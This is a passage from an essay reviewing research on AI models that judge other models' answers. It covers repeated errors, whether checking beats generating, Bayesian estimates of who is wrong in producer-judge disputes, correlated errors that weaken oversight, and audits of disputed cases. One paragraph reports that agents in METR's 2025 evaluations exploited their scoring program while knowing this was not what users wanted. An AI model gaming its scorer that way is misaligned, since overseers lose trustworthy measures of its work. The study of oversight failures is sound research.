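The researchers grouped the mistakes under 49 medical concepts, such as triage and hypertension. They dropped Gemini 3 Pro because Google had discontinued access, which left nine models and 440 model-concept pairs. For each pair, they compared the model's adjusted consistency with the share of the mistakes it repeated, controlling for its accuracy on medical exam questions, which averaged 90%.

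More consistent models repeated more mistakes. The coefficient on consistency was 1.116 in a logistic regression, so an increase of 0.2 in adjusted consistency multiplies the odds of repeating a mistake by about 1.25. A model that repeated 40% of the mistakes would be expected to repeat about 45% if it were that much more consistent. Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, since developers want consistent models for systems that review their own work.

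The obvious explanation is that a consistent model repeats its errors when it checks its own answers. If it misjudges when chest pain is urgent, it will use the same criteria to write its advice and to check it, so the advice will pass. Errors can also repeat when a developer samples a model several times. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues found that errors varying between samples became much rarer in larger models, but repeated errors did not.

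The clinical result gives this explanation only limited support. The result holds when different models are compared, but not within a single model: once the regression allows for overall differences between models, the coefficient falls to 0.147 and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A developer therefore can't use consistency scores to find the medical topics on which a particular model is weak. The comparison between models includes only nine models, and its p-value rises from less than one in a million to 0.036 once the analysis accounts for results from the same model being related.

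The result also depends heavily on the test with incomplete explanations. Without that test, the coefficient drops to 0.617 and the p-value rises to 0.24. This doesn't fit the idea that consistent models stand by their errors, because a high score on that test means that the model acknowledged a gap in its explanation. One would expect such a model to leave out fewer safety warnings, not more. A habit of answering "yes" might explain the pattern better, since it would raise a model's score on that test and nine others and could also make the model more likely to agree with a patient who suggests that the problem is anxiety. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the data are observational. For now, high consistency shouldn't count as evidence that a model is reliable, but the evidence for treating it as a warning sign is weak.

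### Is checking more accurate than producing?

Systems that rely on a model to evaluate its own work assume that evaluating is easier than generating, as Bandyopadhyay (2026) notes in *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* Whether that is true seems to depend as much on where the wrong answers come from as on the task.

The clearest evidence in favor comes from Davidson and colleagues, who trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. All eight learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answer collapsed, while their ability to recognize it declined more slowly.

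Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT 5.4's knowledge of basketball scores from around 2013. Suppose two people propose different scores for the same game and one of them is right. The researchers calculate from the model's acceptance rates that it would accept only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2%, both 10%, and neither 18%. If it accepted both or neither, the check would not show which score was right.

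Models are particularly weak at checking facts that change. After Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one. The researchers found traces of this in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 with the weekly American song chart. The models were less likely to reject a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from the top ten. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

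*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) studied everyday language use, comparing how well models judge whether wording is appropriate in context with how well they produce appropriate wording. Here too, many models were substantially better at judging. The two abilities were only weakly related.

The best-known evidence against the idea that models check answers better than they produce them comes from Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*. They had 14 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several versions of Llama, write several answers to each question and then choose the best one. If the idea were right, the chosen answers should be better than answers picked at random from the same set. In 54 of 56 experiments, they were not significantly better. On school mathematics, Llama 3 70B scored 77.7% with random picks and 78.8% with its chosen answers,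 a difference that chance could explain. On trivia, Llama 2 7B scored 37.1% with random picks and only 20.2% with its chosen answers.

This doesn't show that the models couldn't check their answers. Choosing among a model's answers to a question can help only when some are right and some are wrong. Suppose that on 50 of 100 questions all of a model's answers are right, on 30 all are wrong, and on the other 20 half are right. Picking at random would score 60 on average and picking perfectly would score 70, so even a competent checker would produce a small, easily missed gain. The models are also old.

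But the source of the answers probably matters more than the age of the models. Davidson and colleagues asked models to reject false answers that the researchers had supplied, whereas Jiang and colleagues asked models to reject their own. A model's own wrong answer is one it already found likely, so it should be harder to reject than a basketball score that somebody else altered. Disputes about a producer's answers are the case Jiang and colleagues studied, so the basketball figures are likely to be too optimistic for handling such disputes.

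Studies differ on how closely a model's ability to answer questions is related to its ability to judge answers. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2025) found that models which gave better answers also tended to be better at picking the better of two answers. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found only a weak correlation between answering and judging across 11 models and 21 tasks. These findings could both hold if stronger models tend to be better at both, but a model's success on a particular question is only weakly related to how well it judges an answer to that question.

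By type of task, the results are as follows:

| Task | More accurate mode | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts with little coverage | Checking | Basketball scores around 2013: 50% right when producing, 84% when checking |
| Facts with heavy coverage | Little difference | Both modes become accurate as coverage increases |
| Trivia | Varies by model | Choosing among own answers: from 17 points worse to 3 points better |
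| School mathematics | No reliable difference | Llama 3 70B: 77.7% for a random answer, 78.8% for the chosen one |
| Open-ended instructions | No reliable difference | Llama 3 70B: 6.32 out of 10 for a random answer, 6.46 for the chosen one |
| Wording that suits its context | Checking, for many models | Substantially better at judging than at producing |

The basketball row flatters checking, because a yes/no guess is right half the time and a guessed score almost never is.

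### Which reply to believe in a clash

The table compares accuracy over all cases, whereas a developer with a contradiction in hand needs to know which reply is right in that case. This can be estimated with the same three quantities as before. When a model rejects its own answer, the rejection is correct with probability

(1 − a)(1 − f) / [(1 − a)(1 − f) + a(1 − s)]

The numerator is the share of all answers that are wrong and that the model rejects, and the denominator is the share of all answers that the model rejects, whether right or wrong.

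For the basketball scores, *a* is 0.5, *s* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.12, so a rejection would be correct 81% of the time. This assumes the model rejects its own wrong scores as often as it rejects scores that researchers have altered. If it accepted 60% of its own wrong scores instead of 12%, a rejection would still be correct 67% of the time.

A model's rejections are less reliable on easy questions, because it has few wrong answers to reject. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time, accept 95% of its right answers and accept 12% of its wrong ones. It is a better checker than the model in the basketball example, but only 48% of its rejections are correct. This is what happened with ChatGPT and 7 + 8. A model that almost never gets such a sum wrong is more likely to have made its mistake in the check than in the answer.

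So the more often the model gets that kind of question wrong, the more weight a developer should give to the check relative to the answer. Estimating *a*, *s* and *f* takes a sample of answers whose correctness is known, such as the hundred used for calibration. The sample should be the producer's own answers, and if only a few of them are wrong, the estimate of *f* will be rough.

Some contradictions have nothing to do with how well the model can solve or check a problem. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that agents had exploited the program that scored their work. When asked, the agents said that this was not what the user wanted. These cases are "doubted but accepted" because the scorer passed work that the model itself rejected. The model's self-assessment was right, but a developer who recorded only the score would have wrongly counted the task as a success.

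## Estimating which party is wrong and which conflicts to send to an expert

When the producer endorses an answer that the judge rejects, a developer can estimate which is wrong by working out how many right answers and how many wrong ones would be both endorsed and rejected. In an invented example, a producer writes 1,000 answers, and 80% of them are right. It endorses 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones, while the judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The example also assumes that the producer's endorsement makes no difference to how likely the judge is to accept a right answer, or to accept a wrong one.

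Of the 800 right answers, the producer endorses 760, and the judge rejects a tenth of those, which is 76. Of the 200 wrong answers, the producer endorses 140, and the judge rejects 70% of those, which is 98. That makes 174 endorsed-but-rejected cases, and the judge is right in 98 of them (56%). The other combinations follow in the same way:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total | Judge is right |
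| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both accept | 684 | 42 | 726 | 94% |
| Endorsed but rejected | 76 | 98 | 174 | 56% |
| Doubted but accepted | 36 | 18 | 54 | 67% |
| Both reject | 4 | 42 | 46 | 91% |

This judge is right about 86% of all the answers, but when it rejects an answer the producer endorses, it is right only about 56% of the time. Most of that drop occurs because only 64% of the judge's rejections are correct overall. The producer's endorsement lowers that figure by only eight points, because this producer also endorses most of its wrong answers. The producer's doubts are more informative. An answer that the judge accepts has an 8% chance of being wrong, which rises to 33% if the producer doubts it.

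### How the producer's accuracy changes the odds

As in the previous section, *a* is the share of answers that are right, and *s* and *f* are the shares of right and wrong answers that the producer endorses. Let *t* and *g* be the shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts. By Bayes' rule, an endorsed-but-rejected answer is wrong with probability

(1 − a) f (1 − g) / [(1 − a) f (1 − g) + a s (1 − t)]

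The effect of each rate is easier to see in the odds, meaning the number of wrong answers for every right one:

odds = (1 − a)/a × f/s × (1 − g)/(1 − t)

In the example, this gives 0.25 × 0.74 × 7 = 1.29 wrong answers for every right one, which is the same 56%. For an answer that the model doubts but the judge accepts, the second factor becomes (1 − f)/(1 − s) and the third becomes g/t. The odds are then 0.25 × 6 × 1/3 = 0.5, so one answer in three is wrong.

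Only the first factor depends on the producer's accuracy, and it can outweigh the other two. If the four acceptance rates stay the same, the results are:

| Producer's accuracy | Judge is right when it rejects an endorsed answer | Judge is right when it accepts a doubted answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 77% | 43% |
| 70% | 69% | 54% |
| 80% | 56% | 67% |
| 90% | 36% | 82% |
| 95% | 21% | 90% |

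When the producer is 95% accurate, the judge rejects 35 of the 50 wrong answers but also 95 of the 950 right ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. For answers that the producer endorses and the judge rejects, the break-even point is a producer accuracy of about 84%. If a developer upgrades the producer and keeps the same judge, the judge should be wrong in more of these disputes, even if it grades as well as before. In practice the other rates will probably change too, since a better producer's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot.

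### Where the rates come from

The rates have to come from answers that an expert has labeled. For example, *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on legal questions, compared a judge model's grades for GPT-4o's answers with human grades. The judge and the humans both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The judge rejected 10.8% that the humans accepted, and accepted 0.9% that the humans rejected.

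If the humans were right, GPT-4o's accuracy was 72%, and the judge accepted 85% of the right answers and 3% of the wrong ones. Of the judge's rejections, 28% were mistaken, in some cases because the answer was accurate but less specific than the judge required. Paired with the example's producer, which is right 80% of the time, this judge would be right in 54% of cases where the producer endorsed an answer and the judge rejected it, and in 95% of cases where the producer doubted an answer and the judge accepted it. An expert would find far more to correct among this judge's rejections than among its acceptances, but the reverse could be true of a laxer judge.

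The estimate in the example depends heavily on how often the judge rejects right answers, and a small sample measures that rate imprecisely. If an expert labels 100 answers and finds 80 right, and the judge rejected eight of those 80, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 19%. The chance that the judge is right when it rejects an answer the model endorses then ranges from about 40% to about 70%, even if every other rate is known exactly.

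Averaging over different kinds of question is another source of error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds a judge's acceptance rates into its estimate of a model's performance, with an extension for judges that are more reliable on some outputs than on others. The producer's accuracy also varies, which matters even if the judge is equally good on every kind of question. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers are to easy questions and half to hard ones, and the producer is right 95% of the time on the easy half and 65% on the hard half. The overall accuracy is still 80%, and there are still 174 endorsed-but-rejected cases. But the judge is right in only 21% of the 57 cases on easy questions, compared with 74% of the 117 on hard questions.

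A developer who knows this can side with the producer on the easy questions and with the judge on the hard ones. That leaves about 43 mistakes among the 174 cases, compared with 76 from always following the judge, and takes no expert time beyond the labels.

### When the two make the same mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the judge is no more likely to accept a wrong answer when the producer endorses it. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of the wrong answers that the producer endorses and only about 7% of those it doubts. The judge still accepts 60 of the 200 wrong answers, and none of the rates in the formula has changed. But the number of wrong answers that both parties accept rises from 42 to 56, and only four of the 40 answers that the producer doubts and the judge accepts are wrong, or 10% instead of 33%. The producer's doubts were its most useful contribution, but they now rarely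 identify an error that the judge missed.

Real models do share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the wrong options would match a third of the time. Two models with no known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

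Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such overlap affects verdicts. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

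For two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3 = 65%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, their similarity is 0.28. (The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so it also registers near misses.)

Nine judges then marked other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge had already been measured on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since more accurate models also tend to be more similar to a capable judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges.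 For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate by ten percentage points.

This is a correlation, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause without a way to make a model less similar while keeping it equally capable. For estimating who is wrong, the cause matters less than the fact that a judge accepts wrong answers at a different rate for each producer. A rate measured on one model's answers may be too low for a producer that resembles the judge, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring error rates separately for each pair.

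Goel and colleagues also confirmed across 130 models that more accurate models share more of their mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. A more capable judge may therefore not help.

Extra judges are also not a reliable substitute for an expert. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same legal questions and found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. A majority vote of 15 models that were each right only 70% of the time would be right about 95% of the time if their errors were independent.

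### Judging problems that the judge can't solve

A judge may be least reliable on questions it would get wrong itself. *Do Before You Judge* seems at first to support this. In the study, 11 judges answered questions and also graded the answers of three mostly weaker models. Their grading was measured by F1, which is high only if most of the answers a judge accepts are right and it accepts most of the right ones. On a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 89% when grading answers to questions it had answered correctly and 33% on the rest.

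Much of that gap may come from the mix of right and wrong answers rather than the judge's ability. Weaker models also miss most of the questions that a strong model misses, so few of the answers the judge grades on those questions are right. With the same acceptance rates, the judge from the invented example would have an F1 of 91% if 80% of the answers were right, but only 39% if 10% were right.

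The weak correlation mentioned in the previous section controls for whether the graded answer was right. It was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 combinations of judge and task, and it never reached 0.5. Even on questions they had answered correctly themselves, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 scored only about 60% when judging wrong answers. All 11 judges were too lenient, and on average accepted between 11 and 22 percentage points more answers than were right.

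A simple way to make the judge use what it knows is to have it answer the question first and then include that answer in the judging prompt as a reference. In the paper's example, someone has 20 apples, gives away half, buys 12 and uses 5. The judge's own answer is 17, so it has an obvious reason to reject an answer of 11, though a judge that had wrongly arrived at 11 would have reason to reject the right answer. Including the judge's answer raised the correlation between solving and judging by about 0.35 on average. It also improved the verdicts on the multiple-choice benchmark, but only for judges that answered more than half of the questions correctly, and according to the paper that threshold will differ elsewhere.

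The method also makes shared mistakes more damaging. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own accepts a wrong answer exactly when it has made the same mistake. If the judge fails 60% of the questions the producer fails, and their wrong answers match on a third of the questions both fail, the judge accepts 20% of the producer's wrong answers. If they match on 60% of those questions, it accepts 36%.

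*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* tested this strict form of judging by grading each model against the judge's own multiple-choice answers. Every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because shared errors counted as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. When the producer is the stronger model, a self-written reference is therefore likely to add false rejections, and the resulting "endorsed but rejected" cases should count for less. A reference that an expert has checked avoids both problems. Checking it takes about as much work as settling one dispute, so it is worthwhile mainly when many answers to the same question need grading.

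### Whether a conflict adds to the judge's own confidence

A judge can usually report how sure it is of a verdict, so a developer could send the least confident verdicts to an expert without consulting the producer. In the example, the judge is wrong in 44% of its rejections when the producer disagrees and in 9% when the producer agrees. But if the judge already reported low confidence in the 44% it got wrong, the developer would learn nothing new from the conflict. The developer can check this by grouping labeled cases by the judge's confidence and seeing whether, within each group, the judge is wrong more often when the producer disagrees.

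The closest published test concerns disagreement among judges. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, built a score for the risk that a panel's majority vote is wrong. Their method predicts each judge's verdict from those of the other judges, then combines three signals. One measures how evenly the panel is split. Another compares each judge's confidence with the prediction, using a quantity called cross-entropy:

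−[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

Here *q* is the probability that the judge assigns to one option and *p* is the probability predicted from the others. If the judge assigns 95%, the value is 0.22 when the others imply 90% and 1.54 when they imply 20%. The last signal measures how much the verdicts change when the researchers swap the order of the options or reword the grading instructions. The method needs no labeled answers. It converts each signal to a percentile and combines the percentiles so that one unusually high value raises the total more than it would raise an average.

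On five benchmarks, the combined score ranked the panel's errors better than four scores that used uncertainty alone, though the improvement over the best of these was modest. On general-knowledge questions, the panel was wrong 23% of the time. It was wrong on 6.2% of the half that the combined score rated safest, compared with 7.9% of the half that the best alternative rated safest. On a test of detecting made-up claims, the difference was within the variation between runs.

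This suggests that disagreement carries some information beyond uncertainty, but the evidence is indirect. The gain might come from the rewording test rather than from comparing the judges, and none of the disagreeing parties was defending its own answer. Ba and colleagues also warn that a panel can agree confidently because its members share a bias. A developer could apply the same cross-entropy formula to a producer and a judge, with *q* as the judge's probability that the answer is right and *p* as the producer's. Correcting the producer's overconfidence first would be sensible, since otherwise almost every confident rejection by the judge will look like a serious conflict.

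A system for supporting users of the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory provides evidence about confidence within conflicts. Jiang, Keceli and colleagues (2026), in *AskALCF*, used a fixed list of 28 rules to decide why a chatbot's reply had failed, for example because the documentation lacked the answer or because the search missed it. A model that could search the documentation then checked each decision. The two disagreed on 354 of 2,169 replies, and the researchers compared several policies for when the model should overrule the rules:

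| Policy | Agreement with experts, 99 development cases | Agreement with experts, 45 held-out cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always keep the rules' decision | 73% | 64% |
| Always follow the model | 80% | 71% |
| Follow the model if its confidence is at least 0.8 | 77% | 67% |
| Follow the model if the rules relied on weak evidence | 81% | 71% |

Filtering by confidence was worse than always following the model. The model's confidence was often highest when it agreed with the rules and there was no conflict to resolve. Knowing the basis for the rules' decision helped more. The model was most useful when the rules had inferred a cause from missing evidence, because it could look for that evidence. With only 45 held-out cases, the gap between 67% and 71% is about two cases, and the first party was a set of rules rather than a model whose own work was in dispute. Still, a developer could reasonably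 record the basis for a verdict, such as a failing input that someone can run, alongside the judge's confidence.

### Ranking cases by uncertainty and cost

An expert's review is most valuable when the best decision without it would still be likely to be wrong, or costly if wrong. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *A* the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *R* the cost of rejecting a right one. Without an expert, accepting the answer has an expected cost of p × A and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R. The developer should choose the cheaper option, and an expert who is always right saves whatever cost remains:

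value of a review = the smaller of p × A and (1 − p) × R

The developer can then rank the cases by this value and send them to the expert from the top down until the value drops below the cost of the expert's time. In the original example, with the cost of a false rejection set to 1, the values are:

| | Chance the answer is wrong | Value if both errors cost 1 | Value if a false acceptance costs 10 |
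| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsed but rejected | 56% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Doubted but accepted | 33% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Both accept | 6% | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Both reject | 91% | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If false acceptances and false rejections are equally harmful, conflicts are clearly the best use of the expert's time, starting with answers the model endorses but the judge rejects. If a false acceptance is ten times as harmful, answers the model doubts but the judge accepts come first. The developer should also reject these answers by default, because a one-in-three chance of being wrong is then too high to accept them without review. The expert then looks for the correct answers among them.

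More surprisingly, an answer that both parties accept is now a better candidate for review than one the producer endorses and the judge rejects. Review is most valuable when the choice between accepting and rejecting is closest, which happens when the chance of error is p = R/(A + R). That threshold is 50% when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, but 9% when a false acceptance is ten times worse, which is close to the 6% chance of error among answers that both accept. A policy of reviewing only conflicts therefore misses some of the answers most worth reviewing when false acceptances are much worse than false rejections.

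A developer who has labeled answers can replace these group averages with a *p* for each case, calculated from the producer's accuracy on that type of question and its actual score instead of a simple endorsement. In the earlier check on 100 answers, 15 of the 34 wrong answers and 45 of the 66 right ones had a stated confidence of at least 90%. For an answer in that band, the factor f/s in the odds is (15/34)/(45/66) = 0.65. For an answer with a stated confidence below 70%, it is 2.9, so the odds that the answer is wrong are more than four times as high.

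### Why experts should also see some agreements

In the example, the producer agrees with the judge on 46 of the judge's 140 mistakes. Reviewing a random sample of agreements gives a rough estimate of how many such shared mistakes there are. If an expert reviews 100 of the 726 answers that both parties accepted and finds six wrong, the true share of wrong answers is probably between 3% and 12%, or about 20 to 90 of the 726. That range is wide, but a developer can still use it to see whether shared mistakes are a minor problem or a large one.

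The sample also corrects a bias in the labels. An expert who reviewed only the 228 conflicts would find the judge right in 134 of them (59%), although it is right about 86% of all answers. A developer who estimated the judge's acceptance rates from those labels would make it look much less accurate than it is. With the sample, the developer can weight each reviewed case by the number of cases it represents. If the expert reviews every conflict and 100 of the 726 answers that both parties accept, each conflict counts once and each sampled acceptance counts 7.26 times. The developer also needs a sample of the 46 answers that both parties reject, or the estimates will leave out the right answers among them.

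However, a sample of 100 is too small to test the independence assumption. In the version of the example with shared mistakes, 7.6% of jointly accepted answers are wrong instead of 5.8%, and telling those rates apart reliably would take thousands of reviews. The developer can get more information from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily where shared mistakes are likely, such as on hard questions, as long as the weights correct for the uneven sampling.

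These estimates should exclude cases that the expert never reaches. Jiang and colleagues record an unanswered item as uncertain, not as agreement with the system, so items that an overloaded expert leaves unanswered don't make the judge look more accurate than it is.

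## What checking found when producer and judge disagreed

*Adjudication* means settling a dispute by having an expert, or a procedure stronger than the judge, re-examine the answer. The few published audits of disputes over model-written work differ on which side is usually wrong. In two of them, the most common finding was that the rule or the question could be read in more than one way.

Three of the audits tested model judges. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* compared their grades for proofs with human experts' grades. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, compared a model's verdicts on customer-service agents' actions with those of a program that applies fixed rules. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, compared a model's verdicts on a flight-booking agent with two people's verdicts. The other audits examined the answer key or the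 tests. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, investigated nine answers that their system had approved but that were wrong according to the key, and Elasky and colleagues searched the coding benchmark BigCodeBench for faulty tasks.

| Audit | Who disagreed | Who settled it | Blind to who said what? | Cases | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* | Model judges and human graders | A stronger model, GPT-5.5 | Yes | 40 of 121 disputes | Judges right in 18, humans in 22 |
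| Yu and colleagues | A model judge and a rule-based program | The researchers, from recorded facts | Not stated | All 77 disputes in a sample of 159 actions | Program right in 30, judge in 3; 43 about interpretation, 1 unresolved |
| Mishra and colleagues | A model judge and two annotators | The annotators themselves | Not stated | All 125 disputes in a sample of 207 cases | 121 false alarms and 4 missed violations by the judge |
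| Saldivar and Slivinski | A self-checking system and an answer key | A panel of four models | In one of two rounds | All 9 approved answers that the key rejected | System right in 2, key in 1; 6 ambiguous |
| Elasky and colleagues | Task instructions and tests | Mostly models | No | All 1,140 tasks, disputed or not | Faults in 646 |

### Model judges

The grading study used proofs for problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Human experts had graded 1,000 of them from 0 to 7, with 6 or more counting as a pass. Three inexpensive models graded the same proofs, and a proof passed only if all three passed it. Together they passed 45 proofs that the human grader had failed and failed 76 that the human had passed. GPT-5.5 then graded 40 of these 121 proofs without seeing any earlier grade. It agreed with the three models on 10 of the 25 proofs they had passed and on 8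 of the 15 they had failed.

GPT-5.5 agreed with the judges in 18 of the 40 sampled disputes, or 45%, which slightly understates how often it would agree with them across all 121. The sample included more than half of the disputed passes but only a fifth of the disputed fails, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the judges more often on the fails. Weighting each group by its share of all the disputes gives 48%. With so few cases sampled, the figure for all 121 could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 63%, so the audit can't show which side is more reliable.

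Some of these disputes come from the grading scale. The judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, and 32 of the 45 disputed passes had a human grade of 4 or 5. A judge that agreed such a proof was mostly right but had a gap would still have to choose between 1, a clear fail, and 6, a pass. GPT-5.5 had to use the same scale, and when it agreed with the human that a disputed pass should fail, it gave a 0 or a 1, on average 2.9 points away from the human's grade.

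In its explanations, GPT-5.5 typically accepted the outline of the argument and then relied on one technical ruling, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Being better at mathematics doesn't give a model any authority on that question. The benchmark's marking scheme for each problem might have settled some of these cases, but neither the judges nor GPT-5.5 received it.

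Yu and colleagues studied the more factual question of whether an agent had broken an airline's or a shop's written policy when it changed a booking or an order. They selected 160 such changes, deliberately including many that their checking program had flagged. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversation up to each change and the relevant policy clauses, but not the program's verdict. The model gave a verdict on 159 of the changes and agreed with the program on 52% of them, about as often as expected by chance.

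The researchers looked up the disputed facts in the recorded data. In 30 of the 77 disputes, the judge had a fact wrong. Four times it judged a booking made 23 hours earlier too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. Seven times it rejected a cabin change because the passenger might already have flown part of the trip, although every flight was in the future. The program was wrong in three disputes because it missed a refund to the wrong card and two exchanges of an item for the same item.

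Another 43 disputes were about what the policy meant. In 24 of them, the judge accepted one "yes" from the customer as consent to several announced changes, but the program required a separate "yes" for each. The other 19 concerned a requirement that the agent list the details of a change before the customer agrees, which the program leaves out because a fixed rule can't check it. The judge is right in 46 of the 77 disputes if its reading of the policy is correct in all 43 cases, and in only three if its reading is wrong in all of them.

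The audit's 30–3 result in the program's favor obscures two problems. The choice of reading affects the study's main measurements more than the judge's factual mistakes do. An airline agent without safeguards broke the policy in 66% of its changes if each change needs its own "yes", but in 37% if one "yes" covers them all. The program's three mistakes also affected the measurements. After Yu and colleagues added two rules to catch them, the measured violation rate for the retail agent with safeguards rose from 3.3% to 6.9%.

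Yu and colleagues wrote the program they were auditing, so they had an interest in the outcome. That interest is unlikely to have biased their findings about the age of a booking, which anyone can recompute from the records, but it could more easily have affected how they decided whether a dispute was about facts or interpretation.

Mishra and colleagues' judge had a simpler fault: it flagged far too many cases. It assessed whether a flight-booking agent had broken any of four rules, such as the requirement to get the customer's explicit confirmation before changing a booking. Two of the researchers labeled 208 cases and disagreed on only one. In the other 207, they found 42 violations (20%), while the judge flagged 159 (77%). The judge caught 38 of the 42 but also raised 121 false alarms.

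The judge and the annotators gave the same verdict in 39.6% of cases. If the judge had flagged 159 cases at random, they would have agreed on 34.1%. Corrected for chance in the same way as the consistency scores, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) is only 0.08 out of 1.

The low value doesn't show how much this judge's error rate depended on its verdict. The judge was wrong about three times in four when it objected to what the agent had done, but in only 4 of 48 cases when it had no objection. Its objections about missing confirmation were all mistaken, probably because the agent almost never changed a booking and so rarely had anything to confirm.

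The judge had looked reliable in an earlier test. The researchers ran it repeatedly on 50 conversations, and it gave the same label more than 90% of the time. But that test couldn't have detected any mistakes the judge made every time.

No third party settled the 125 disputes, so any mistake by the annotators counts against the judge. Their near-perfect agreement makes careless errors unlikely, but two colleagues could share a reading of a rule that other people would reject. The cases may also be harder to judge than those in ordinary use. They came from tests in which another model tried to provoke violations, and Mishra and colleagues had trained some of those models on this judge's verdicts, which could have taught them to find its weak points.

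Kappa was close to zero in both policy studies, but the disagreements need different remedies. Mishra and colleagues replaced their judge with programmed checks for all the rules, but their main result barely changed. With the judge, their best testing models could get the agent to break 60% of its 20 rules at least once. With the programmed checks, the figure was 55%, because only one rule had been counted as broken on false alarms alone. In most of the disputes that Yu and colleagues found, the airline or shop first has to decide what its policy requires, so a better judge wouldn't resolve them.

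### Answer keys and tests

Saldivar and Slivinski tested whether the producer has made a mistake when its answer doesn't match the key. They used Theoria, a system that explicitly approves or withholds its answers. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution as a chain of small steps, each with a stated justification. Judge models then check every step. The system allows a limited number of repairs and releases the answer only if every step passes.

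Theoria was tested on 185 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in mathematics, science and the humanities. The questions came from a subset whose answers other researchers had already verified. Of the 105 answers Theoria released, nine contradicted the answer key.

Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, voted on each of the nine cases. They could choose Theoria's answer, choose the key's or call the case ambiguous, and a verdict needed at least three votes for the same side. They voted once with the answers labeled A and B, and once with their sources identified. Theoria won two cases in both rounds and the key won one. Saldivar and Slivinski classified the other six as ambiguous.

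The researchers concluded that knowing the source of each answer made little difference to the models' votes. The totals support this, since Theoria's answers received 16 of 36 votes without labels and 15 with them. But two of the nine verdicts changed between rounds. On one problem, three models favored Theoria and none favored the key without labels, while one favored Theoria and two favored the key with them. On the other, Theoria went from two votes without labels to three with them, which was enough for a verdict. The labels may have caused these changes, but models can also vote differently when asked the same thing twice, and the researchers didn't repeat either round to check.

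The paper also gives Theoria a "favorable" score of 105 out of 105, which credits released answers that contradict the key but are defensible. That score is hard to reconcile with the case where three of the four models preferred the key without labels and all four preferred it with them. If the panel's verdicts are right, between 93% and 99% of the released answers are correct, depending on how many of the six ambiguous answers are correct, compared with 91% when scored against the key alone.

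Disputes over code often arise simply because the task is faulty. To find faulty tasks in BigCodeBench, Elasky and colleagues had models debate solutions to each task. They then gave another model the transcript, along with the task's instructions, tests and reference solution, and asked it whether the task was fair. They treated disagreement between two well-reasoned debaters as a sign that the task might be faulty.

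In 358 cases, a test crashed or required something impossible, so it could reject a right answer. In 243 cases, a test was so weak that a trivial program could pass it, so it could accept a wrong answer. The most common fault, with 552 cases, was an instruction with two or more reasonable readings. Some tasks had several of these faults.

One task called for a series of dates that included both the first and last day of a range. January 1 to January 10 is ten dates, but the test required nine because it subtracted the start date from the end date. The judge accepted both debaters' programs, which returned ten dates, but the test rejected them. In another task, the instructions required programs to read a constant that the test file never defined, so every program that followed the instructions crashed. One debater had defined the constant in its program as a precaution, but the tests rejected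 that program as well.

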